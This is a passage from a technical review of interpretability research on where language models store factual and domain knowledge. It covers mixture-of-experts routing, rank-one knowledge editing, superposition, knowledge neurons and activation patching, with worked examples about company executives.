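These correlations are high partly because patching highlights much the same places in almost any task. The researchers also set values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which removes many small differences. Even so, individual positions differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

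Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations usable while adding new ones that the base model cannot use.

The changes were much larger for refusal, a behaviour that post-training deliberately teaches. Du and colleagues extracted a direction associated with refusal from the base model and another from the post-trained Llama, then added each to the post-trained model's activations. The post-trained model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

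Other measurements also suggest that post-training leaves most of the structure unchanged. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive points in the training of three model families. The median correlations between consecutive rankings were 0.84 to 0.94 during pre-training and above 0.99 during post-training, though these figures also depend on how much training separates the two points. Instruction tuning also made little difference in the CEO experiments, but the base models had probably already learned most of the tested facts. None of this shows where a model would store a new fact, such as last quarter's revenue.

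### How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

Mixture-of-experts models might seem to offer an easier way to find a domain, because each layer already contains separate MLP blocks, the experts. For each token, a router multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix P to get one score per expert:

g = P·h

It keeps the k experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights s that add up to 1, and combines the experts' outputs:

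output = Σ s_e · MLP_e(h)

If a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and uses the top two for each token, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the others are not run for that token. Every layer has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in one layer is unrelated to expert 3 in the next. Ordinary training does not assign topics to experts. Developers often add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts, which helps keep some from going unused.

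### Whether experts specialise by topic

How much experts specialize by topic has varied by model. *OLMoE* (2024) describes an open model that uses eight of its 64 experts in each layer for every token. If topic made no difference, each expert would get 12.5% of the tokens from any kind of text, but the actual shares varied with the text. In Mixtral, an earlier model that uses two of eight experts per layer, the shares stayed close to the uniform 25%. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that Mixtral's developers probably created its experts from an existing model's MLP blocks, which could explain why the experts are so alike.

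Topic is also hard to separate from vocabulary. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that some tokens went to the same few experts regardless of context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that context mattered more in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In the first layer, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in everyday and programming text, but the overlap shrank in later layers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as narrow task specialists. One in OLMoE's layer 4 responds to patent and legal citations, including the "v." between the parties to a case, but recognising a citation takes far less than knowing the law.

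OLMoE looks much less specialised in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), by Wang, Xu and colleagues. They sorted the subjects of MMLU into nine domains, one of which combines business, management, accounting and marketing with law. For each domain, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weight in each layer. They measured the overlap between two domains' lists as the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts across both. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78. The average overlap was about 0.87 in OLMoE and two other models. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts took 30% to 71% of the routing weight.

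The two accounts of OLMoE probably differ because they are based on different tokens. The developers counted tokens throughout each text, while Wang, Xu and colleagues mainly recorded routing at the last token of a question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same few words on every subject, so the router may pick the same experts there even if its choices for the rest of the question vary by subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues also report that financial jargon spreads over many experts depending on context, but this is a qualitative observation from a case study of individual words.

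Zhou and colleagues counted the important neurons inside each expert and found partial specialisation. For a typical domain, such as medicine or code, 13% to 23% of experts held more than their expected share of the neurons important only to that domain. Together they held 66% to 83% of those neurons. Their share of tokens from that domain was also 4 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of tokens from other domains. But most experts contained neurons for several domains, so an expert can be used more for one topic and still handle others.

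### Frequent use and stored knowledge

A router may send many financial tokens to an expert for reasons that have little to do with finance. Because the router only multiplies a vector by a matrix, tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores:

‖P·h₁ − P·h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this bound and argue that expert specialisation follows from how the model arranges its activations. Annual reports are full of numbers, dates, currency signs and formal phrases. An expert that processes numerals would be activated as often by football results as by an annual report.

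Routing can still reveal a text's topic. *GigaChat Family* (2025) reports that texts about sport, cooking, biology and programming formed separate clusters according to which experts processed them. This does not show that those experts supply the facts.

Removing an expert would show whether the model needs it. The router would send its tokens to the next-best expert. If the financial answers stayed as accurate, the necessary knowledge would have to be available elsewhere. If they got worse, the expert might still do a general job that isn't specific to finance. Suppose an expert handles 30% of the tokens in financial text and 5% in recipes. Removing it disturbs six times the share of tokens in financial text, so the financial answers would probably get worse by more even if the expert did the same job in both. A better comparison would remove another expert with an equal share of the financial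 tokens. It would also test the model on other text with many numbers, such as sports statistics.

Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the most-used experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, but acknowledge that their test lacked matched controls. In the three layers they highlight, correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model left more than a third of the questions unanswered. When it did answer, it did worse than random guessing among four options, so it had lost more than subject knowledge, as in the legal ablations.

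Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, increased the router's weights for the experts that scored highest for a domain. They scored each expert by multiplying how often the router chose it for that domain by how much it favoured the domain's most influential tokens over ordinary ones. Strengthening one expert this way improved mathematics scores in all ten models they tested. Strengthening about 1% of experts raised GPT-OSS-20B's average score in mathematics and three sciences from 63.4% to 67.1%.

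These gains suggest that changing the routing can help, but the paper's own results give reason to doubt its explanation. On biology questions, multiplying the selected experts' weights by 5 raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%. Multiplying them by 0.1, which should weaken the experts, also raised accuracy, to 77.0%, the same score as multiplying by 10. Strengthening only the top five or ten experts lowered accuracy to about 73%. Do and colleagues did not report results for randomly chosen experts, or for one subject's experts on another subject's questions, so the improvement may not depend on biology experts.

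### Experts trained on separate domains

Developers can also decide in advance where new domain knowledge will go. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, October 2026) converted Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B into mixture-of-experts models. Each converted layer kept the original MLP block as a general expert and gained two copies of it, one for law and one for biomedicine.

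They first trained the routers on 256 examples from each kind of text. For general text, the loss was −log p₀, where p₀ is the weight given to the general expert. For specialist text, it was −log(1 − p_wrong), where p_wrong is the weight given to the other domain's expert. This penalised weight on the wrong specialist but not on the general expert. Then they trained on each domain in turn, updating only that domain's experts and the routers.

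The table gives average scores on each group of tests.

| Model | Biomedical | Legal | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 66.2 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with added experts | 68.4 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B, original | 71.2 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B, with added experts | 73.3 | 72.2 | 70.1 |

After training, the router included the right specialist for 90% to 98% of legal and biomedical inputs. Versions that started with random routers did so for 43% to 70%. However, these models appear to use two of their three experts at a time, so a random choice would include the right one about 67% of the time.

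Keeping the experts' training separate helped, especially in biomedicine. When Cao and colleagues let training on each domain update both specialist experts, Llama's biomedical score fell to 62.3%, below the original model's. When they skipped only the initial router training, the score was still 67.2%. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested that separate training text leads to separate neurons, but Cao and colleagues imposed the separation themselves.

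Even in this design, the legal expert contains more than legal knowledge, because it began as a copy of a general MLP block. Any law the model had learned earlier also remains in the original blocks and the attention weights. The design locates only the additional training. If the legal score depends on that training alone, switching off the legal experts should return Llama to about 60% on law and leave its biomedical score unchanged. A bank could replace a finance expert built in the same way when accounting rules changed, but the old rules could remain in the rest of the model.

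## Editing as a test of location

An added expert lets developers replace the training for a whole domain, but many corrections in finance concern a single fact, such as the name of a new chief executive. Researchers can make such corrections by changing the weights of one layer, and some treat a successful edit as evidence that the layer stored the fact. If they were right, a researcher could map financial knowledge simply by trying the same correction in every layer and seeing where it worked best.

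### A rank-one edit, step by step

After their causal-tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called rank-one model editing (ROME). ROME treats the value matrix W of one MLP block as a lookup table that turns the activations of the block's neurons, k, into the block's output, W·k. Meng and colleagues call k a key, but it contains the activations of all the block's neurons, not the input weights of one neuron.

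Suppose that Patel replaces Jones as chief executive of Acme. The edit takes three steps:

1. **Find the entry for Acme.** The researcher runs the model on short random texts that end in "Acme" and averages the block's activations at the last token of the name. The average is k*.
2. **Find the output that gives the new answer.** An optimiser searches for a vector v* that makes "Patel" likely after "The CEO of Acme is" when it replaces the block's output at "Acme". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Acme is a", so that the model still treats Acme as a company.
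3. **Change the table.** The researcher replaces W with a matrix W′ that returns v* for k*:

W′ = W + (v* − W·k*)·uᵀ / (uᵀ·k*), where u = C⁻¹·k*

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. C records which activations tend to occur together in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other entries small. The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. The edit is confined to W, but it can still change nearly every number in that matrix by a small amount.

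The formula also shows how an edit for one company can affect another. For another company with activations k, the output changes by the same vector, v* − W·k*, multiplied by (uᵀ·k)/(uᵀ·k*). If that ratio is 0.1 for Birch, a tenth of Acme's correction is added to what the model retrieves for Birch.

### Success, rewording and side effects

An edit has to pass at least three tests. The model should give the new answer to the original prompt (edit success), give it when the prompt is reworded (generalisation), and keep its answers about other facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues tested all three with false statements, which the model was unlikely to have learned already. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They also checked for side effects by testing whether the model still answered correctly about similar subjects.

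The table gives their results for GPT-J, in percent.

| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Edit success alone would not distinguish the three methods. Ordinary fine-tuning also gave the new answer for most similar subjects, and the limited version often failed when the wording changed.

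Asking about a different relation for the same subject reveals a weakness that this table does not show. *Precise Localization of Memories*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2025, describes an edit that changes the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles. The edited model then also names Los Angeles as the previous host. On a dataset that mostly tests other facts about the same subject, only 37.4% of GPT-J's answers stayed the same after a ROME edit. The first step of ROME makes such errors likely, because k* identifies the subject and not the question. After an edit to Acme's chief executive, the model might also name Patel as its founder.

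Meng and colleagues nevertheless thought their edits supported their account of storage. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best around layer 18 of 48, close to the layers where causal tracing had found the strongest effects at the subject's name. They concluded that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". Yet they conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of those blocks cannot show that the original fact was stored there.

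### Medical edits at four depths

In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) drew a similar conclusion about medicine. They took questions from two medical exam datasets and kept those a model answered wrongly. They then inserted the bare answer, a reference passage or an explanation that the model had written from the passage.

To find the best place to edit, the researchers sampled 100 questions and edited four blocks of layers in each of three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the blocks were layers 4–8, 11–15, 18–22 and 25–29. Layers 4–8 worked best in all three models. Editing them gave scores of 0.433 to 0.583 in Llama-3.1-8B, with the highest for explanations of 200 to 250 tokens, and 0.333 to 0.533 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen2.5-7B scored above 0.40 in the deep layers too. The researchers inferred that models store medical knowledge mainly in shallow layers.

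The choice of questions undermines this inference. The models had answered every question wrongly, so the experiment measured where researchers could insert an answer rather than where the models stored medical knowledge they already had.

The layer scores may also be less informative than they look. The paper's main results average success on the edited question, success on a new clinical case and retention of earlier knowledge. If the layer scores are calculated the same way, an unedited model would get 0, 0 and 1, which averages to 0.333, the same as the lowest score for Llama-3.2-3B. The scores quoted for layers 4–8 are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which would fit groups of 20 questions with three results each. In that case, 0.583 and the next-best score, 0.550, differ by two results out of 60.

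Chen, Luo and colleagues contrast their result with the middle layers that Meng and colleagues identified for general facts. But ROME's default for editing general facts in GPT-J is layer 6 of 28. Layers 4–8 may be a good place to edit many models, whatever the subject. Editing answers to geography questions in the same four blocks would test this.

### Tracing scores and editing success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between storage and editing one fact at a time. They selected 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used causal tracing to score the MLP blocks around each layer. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers and scored each edit by

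rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises p from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best in the layers with high tracing scores. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing scores and rewrite scores, which measure how well an edit worked, was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

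The 94.7% figure is weaker evidence about good editing sites than it seems, because average rewrite scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer. ROME changes the edited layer's output at the subject's name, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. Edits there would therefore usually fail regardless of where the model stored the fact.

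Scores elsewhere were also nearly perfect, which left little variation for the tracing score to explain. Scores on reworded prompts varied more, but the result was similar. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing score raised this to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues separately examined 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Even for these, the tracing score added only 0.2 percentage points.

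As in the earlier case of Jones and Patel, an edit can override a fact that remains elsewhere in the model. If layers 8 to 12 together put "Jones" ahead by 6 points, an edit in layer 16 that adds 9 points to "Patel" puts "Patel" ahead by 3. The changed answer doesn't show which layers supplied "Jones".

A layer's high tracing score doesn't mean that changing its weights is the best way to replace the model's answer. A failed edit also doesn't show that a layer lacks the fact, as the last layer of GPT-J illustrates.

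### A closer match between tracing and editing

One possible objection is that ROME and causal tracing test different things. Tracing restores a true answer after noise has hidden the subject, while ROME inserts a false answer into an undisturbed prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model had already learned. The task closest to tracing, Fact Forcing, adds noise to the subject and edits the weights until the model gives the true answer anyway.

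Fact Forcing restored a weak link between tracing scores and editing success. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned five neighbouring layers, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 66.6%. For the other tasks, the gain was at most about 1.5 percentage points. For erasing facts it was at most 0.3 points, although knowing where a fact is should be especially useful for removing it. They acknowledge that Fact Forcing has little practical use, since models don't normally need to recognise a name like Acme through artificial noise.

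In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) also challenged the inference from successful editing to location, but they studied whether a model answers truthfully rather than whether it knows a particular fact. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and added a "truthful" direction to those heads' outputs. This worked much better than the same intervention on 16 random heads, which would normally count as good evidence of location.

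The selected heads lost their advantage over random ones when the intervention was improved. With the best possible edit trained for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the selected one. Both were about as effective as fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of those five had a high probe score. A random baseline can therefore mislead if the intervention suits the selected parts better than the random ones.

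### Good layers for editing

Some layers are still more useful to edit than others. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, searched for the best editing layer in GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Using a refined version of ROME, they compared editing one fixed layer for a whole dataset with editing the best layer for each fact. On one set of questions, Llama-2-7B scored 0.967 with the fixed layer and 0.969 with the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger for Gemma on biographical text, where the scores were 0.854 and 0.930.

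A layer chosen using a tenth of a dataset also worked well on the rest, and good layers largely carried over between datasets but not between models. Datta and colleagues conclude that the best layer depends on the model and hardly on the data. They did not test medical or financial facts, but their result supports a simpler explanation of the medical edits, that layers 4–8 suited those models for reasons unrelated to medicine.

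Their method for finding a good layer avoids trial edits. For each layer, it calculates how the model's error on the old answer and its error on the new answer would change with the layer's weights, giving two gradients, and sums their products over a sample of facts:

score(layer) = Σ g_old · g_new

Editing the layer with the highest score worked better than editing randomly chosen layers, especially on reworded questions, where accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 0.815 with the selected layer and 0.592 with random ones. Causal tracing also identified better layers than random selection did, but the gradient method's overall score in GPT-2 XL was about 2% higher on average. The result for tracing is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because tracing can identify a reasonable layer for a model when averaged over many facts, even if it cannot predict which layer suits a particular fact.

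*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found an even smaller benefit from causal tracing in a version of Gemma 3 that handles images as well as text. Edits to layers chosen by causal tracing succeeded 95.22% of the time, compared with 94.77% for edits to the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised success to 96.00% but lowered generalisation from about 93% to 91%.

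The strongest evidence that facts can be located more precisely comes from *Precise Localization of Memories*. Its method selects the neurons that directly push the model towards the old answer and changes only their value vectors. In GPT-J, this left 84.2% of the answers to the relation-changing questions unchanged, compared with 37.4% for ROME, and both methods' edits succeeded more than 99% of the time. However, the edited model's text became more repetitive than after a ROME edit. The new method's update succeeded only 66.6% of the time when applied to neurons selected by the method of Dai and colleagues, so the choice of neurons clearly matters. But neurons that directly influence the answer word are good places to override an answer, whether or not they store the fact behind it.

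### Editing facts about British companies

In *CACHE-UK*, Lakra and Feng (2026) edited financial facts like the one in the Acme example. They collected more than 700 facts about 66 UK companies, including their chief executives, headquarters and industry sectors. One edit changed the head of BP from Bernard Looney to Murray Auchincloss.

Lakra and Feng used OpenLLaMA-3B with 4-bit weights to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so rounding can erase a small edit. They therefore left the main weights alone and made rank-one changes to a small LoRA module that they had already trained on financial text. After each edit, they tested the model on facts that should not change, and they weakened the next edit if the damage was too great.

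All five methods they compared succeeded about 100% of the time on the original prompts. On reworded prompts, their own method succeeded 28% of the time, against 22% for the best alternative and 15% for ROME. Their measure of damage to more than 1,100 other facts was about 55% for their method and 61% to 66% for the others. Small differences mean little, because the results come from a single run and the researchers had to adapt the other methods to the 4-bit model. But the drop from about 100% to 28% is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that most edits taught the model to complete one sentence without changing what else it would say about the company.

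The experiment also illustrates why a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored. The LoRA module changed the attention weights, while Meng and colleagues had concluded that facts are stored in MLP blocks. If success did show location, the perfect success rate would mean that knowledge of BP's chief executive was stored in a module the researchers had added themselves.

### What an editor needs in practice

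Someone maintaining a model for a bank could find a good layer to edit by testing a sample of old and new facts, without knowing where the model stores them. After changing Acme's chief executive in the model, the editor should ask who runs Acme, wording the question several ways, and then ask who founded Acme, who audits it, and who runs Birch. The editor should also ask which company Patel runs, because Meng and colleagues found that ROME changes an association in only one direction.

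One appointment can require several edits. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) uses the example of Twitter in 2021, when Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, succeeded Jack Dorsey as chief executive. The change made both men's previous titles out of date.

Repeated edits can also damage a model's other abilities. Chen, Luo and colleagues made 100 medical edits in sequence with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads changes over several layers. Llama-3.1-8B's scores on general factual questions and school mathematics fell from 51.9% and 77.9% to zero. With AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge, they fell only to 48.4% and 76.5%. Both methods edited the same layers, so choosing good layers was not enough to prevent the collapse.

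For facts that change often, supplying the current answer in the prompt may be safer than editing the model's weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods that retrieve updated facts in this way remain robust after single and repeated edits. These methods don't require choosing which weights to edit, but they leave the old fact in the weights, where it could still influence other answers.

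## Why localisation results disagree

Dai and colleagues found knowledge neurons mostly in the top layers of BERT, while Meng and colleagues traced facts to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The studies of legal tasks and school subjects reached opposite conclusions about whether a domain has its own neurons. Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly predicts where an edit will work. Some of these conflicts would remain even with perfect measurement, because a network can use the same neurons for unrelated subjects and store the same information in more than one place. Others come from the methods, which several groups have now tested directly.

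### Three features in two neurons

In superposition, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. The smallest example has two neurons and three features. Suppose the features stand for collateral, migraines and volcanoes, and have these directions:

collateral = (1, 0)

migraine = (−0.5, 0.87)

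volcano = (−0.5, −0.87)

Two neurons can represent three features as directions of length 1, each 120 degrees from the other two. The next layer computes a reading for each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction. A text about collateral produces the vector (1, 0), which is the collateral direction, so the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes them, leaving no error in this example.

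This works only if the features rarely occur together. A text about both collateral and migraines gives (0.5, 0.87), so both features read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, their vectors cancel out and every reading is zero. A network therefore loses less by sharing neurons between collateral and volcanoes than between collateral and interest rates, which often appear in the same text.

The table shows how strongly each feature reads when it is the only one active.

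| Feature | Both neurons on | First neuron off | Second neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Migraine | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Volcano | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Switching off the first neuron erases collateral and removes a quarter of the strength of migraine and volcano. A researcher who tested only financial text would miss the effect on the other two features and might call it a collateral neuron. Switching off the second neuron leaves collateral intact but turns both migraine and volcano into (−0.5, 0), which makes them indistinguishable.

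Deleting a direction instead of a neuron doesn't avoid the problem in such a small space. Removing everything along the migraine direction reduces collateral to 0.75. The loss of 0.25 is the square of the cosine between the two directions, (−0.5)². In a model with thousands of dimensions, two directions might have a cosine of 0.1, and removing one would then reduce the other by only 1%.

### One direction, many neurons

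A model can also encode a property along a single direction to which every neuron contributes a little. Suppose four neurons encode whether a company is a bank along the direction v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and a bank produces the activations (1, 1, 1, 1). The projection onto v is 2, and turning off any one neuron only reduces it to 1.5. A search for a single "bank neuron" would therefore find none with a large effect, even though one direction encodes the whole property.

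Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for such directions. The researcher first names a variable, such as whether the company is a bank, and writes pairs of prompts in which it differs. The method then patches the activations along one direction only. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the patch from prompt A into prompt B as

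x_B′ = x_B + (p_A − p_B)·v

where p_A and p_B are the readings of the two activations along v. Training adjusts v until the patch changes the model's answer as a change in the variable should. The same procedure works with several directions at once.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues used a later version of the method on Alpaca-7B, which had to decide whether an amount lay between two prices. They could explain its answers with two yes-or-no variables, one for each end of the price range. Each variable took up few of the directions the method had learned but was spread over many coordinates of the residual stream. A study that counted neurons and one that counted directions could therefore reach different results for this model and both be correct.

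One direction is a larger unit than one neuron, though. In a layer with 4,000 neurons, training adjusts all 4,000 numbers in v, so a researcher has far more freedom to find a direction that works than a neuron that works.

### Backup components

Redundancy can make an important part of a model look unimportant in an ablation. Suppose an attention head adds 4 points to the model's score for "Jones" after "The CEO of Acme is". A second head normally adds nothing, but adds 3 points when the first is off. Switching off the first head alone lowers the score by only 1 point, and switching off the second alone changes nothing. Switching off both lowers it by 4.

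Real models contain such backups. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They identified 26 attention heads involved in producing "Mary", including backups for the heads that normally copy the name. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that patching a whole component can also miss parts that matter when later layers contain backups.

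A small effect from ablating one part alone is weak evidence that the part is unimportant. The CEO units in Llama-2 may be an example, since some answers failed only when two groups of them were turned off together. Ablating parts in groups would reveal more of these dependencies, but there are too many possible groups to test them all.

Redundancy may matter especially for models that a bank has trained further on its own documents. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues, who found that models store facts learned in fine-tuning redundantly across layers. The copies help answer different kinds of multi-step questions, so editing one copy could correct some answers and leave others out of date.

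### A search for facts that also finds grammar

A method for finding stored facts should behave differently when there is no fact to find. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested Dai and colleagues' method on grammar. They took 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those", put each into 1,000 sentences, and looked for the neurons that made BERT choose the right form.

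The search found the same neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". It found a second neuron for every combination with "these" or "those". Setting this second neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" that the researchers had not used in the search. It also affected "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to, so the neuron seems to reflect word frequencies as well as grammar.

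Niu and colleagues found the neurons for grammar in the same upper layers as the ones for facts, and by their measures the two sets were about equally concentrated. The list of neurons for grammar was also short, partly because they, like Dai and colleagues, adjusted the threshold until two to five neurons remained. A short list is therefore no evidence that the neurons store a fact.

Setting the grammar neurons to zero reversed the model's choice between the two forms in at most 5.2% of cases. From this and similar results, Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of word use and not knowledge. The first claim fits their evidence, but the second depends on what counts as knowledge. Many people would say that a pattern that reliably produces "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" counts. Two neurons could also hold part of the relevant information even if setting them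 to zero doesn't reverse the choice, because many other parts of the model support it.

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* applies the standard that knowledge should carry over to equivalent statements. After ROME, a model-editing method, was used to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". These failures are good evidence that the edits changed something narrower than a fact, but weaker evidence about how the model stored the original fact, because an edit can override an association without being stored the same way.

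### The same fact in different words

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how far the neurons for a fact depend on the wording of the question. They searched for knowledge neurons separately for each wording and calculated

consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings / all neurons found

If three wordings of a fact produce ten different neurons, and two of these appear for more than one wording, the fact's consistency score is 0.2. The researchers used three localisation methods on GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. All three methods classed 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B.

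These percentages depend on the threshold, so the scores are more informative. In Llama-3-8B, inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03. Even the "consistent" ones averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, so more than four in five of their neurons appeared for only one wording. The paper also reports a very large statistical difference between the two groups, but this adds little because the researchers grouped the facts by that same score.

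They then erased the neurons found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B, the erasure scored 0.34 on the original question and 0.04 on rewordings, where higher scores mean more successful erasure. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score on rewordings of inconsistent facts to 0.40, but also roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Removing a larger set of neurons would do more damage in any case, so this last result is harder to interpret than the failure on rewordings.

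Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that many neurons are specific to the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from noise in the attribution scores, which could move a neuron above or below the cut-off after a slight change in wording. But noise alone would not explain why the effect of erasing neurons carried over to reworded questions so much better for facts with higher consistency scores.

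### The same fact in different kinds of question

Changing a prompt's format is a bigger change than rewording it, because the model has to do something different with the fact. Elhelo and colleagues tested this with five relations, including the city where a company has its headquarters. The formats included open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true-or-false.

First they followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 stages of its training. If every format drew on one shared store, a fact the model could use in one format should become available in any other format it had already learned. This did not happen in 47.9% of 1,031 cases. However, the researchers counted a format as learned once the model could use 25% of the facts in it, so some failures may come from formats the model had only partly mastered.

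They also measured how much each source contributed to the variation in the final model's answers. Rewordings within a format accounted for 39% of it, differences between facts for 35%, and particular combinations of fact and format for 23%. A study that asks each question in only one way could easily mistake an effect of wording for a property of the fact.

To look for separate parts inside the model, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask over the MLP neurons and attention heads for each fact and format. The mask had to meet four aims:

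- Switching off the selected parts should remove the answer in that format.
- Copying their activations into a prompt with the subject hidden should restore the answer.
- Neither intervention should affect other facts in that format, or the same fact in other formats.
- The selection should be as small as possible.

The masks were evaluated on wordings not used in training. In OLMo-2-7B, for the official languages of countries, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. All other effects were 8% or less. Across three models, the sets of neurons for the same fact in two formats had an average overlap of 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers.

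Company headquarters gave the cleanest separation in the study. In OLMo-2-7B, the parts for answering open questions about headquarters scored 0.03 on a measure where 0 means that ablating them removes the target completely and changes nothing else. The parts for judging statements about headquarters scored 0.24.

These results are strong evidence that some parts of the model serve one fact in one format, but they don't rule out that the model also has a store shared across formats. The training penalised any mask that affected other formats, so it would have left out neurons that support a fact in every format. If shared neurons contributed 6 points to an answer and format-specific neurons contributed 4, the training would select only the format-specific neurons, and the masks for different formats would hardly overlap.

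The researchers reply that a part tied to both a fact and a format must already encode which fact it serves, so whether it is called storage or retrieval makes little difference. But the difference matters to someone editing the model, because changing a shared store could correct the fact in every format, while changing a format-specific part would correct it in only one.

Reasoning can also reduce the effect of an ablation. Switching off the parts for the tested format lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on questions about landmarks and their countries by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it first reasoned step by step. Switching off the parts for other formats affected reasoning more than direct answers, which suggests that reasoning uses the parts for several formats. An auditor who checks whether a bank's model has forgotten a fact should therefore let the model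 reason before it answers.

### How the set-up changes a patching map

Patching results depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, while others have replaced it with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They patched the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, at the subject's last token.

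The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when the input was corrupted with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across different numbers of blocks, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. This weakens the best-known evidence that facts sit in middle MLP blocks, because only the corruption differed, while the model, the token and the type of component stayed the same. However, noise doesn't always exaggerate how concentrated the effect is, since replacement produced the more concentrated result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

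Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates activations that never occur in normal use, so some parts of the model stop working as usual. Their tentative evidence comes from the sentences about John and Mary. One early head helps the model detect that a name has occurred twice, but when noise was added, it appeared to harm the answer.

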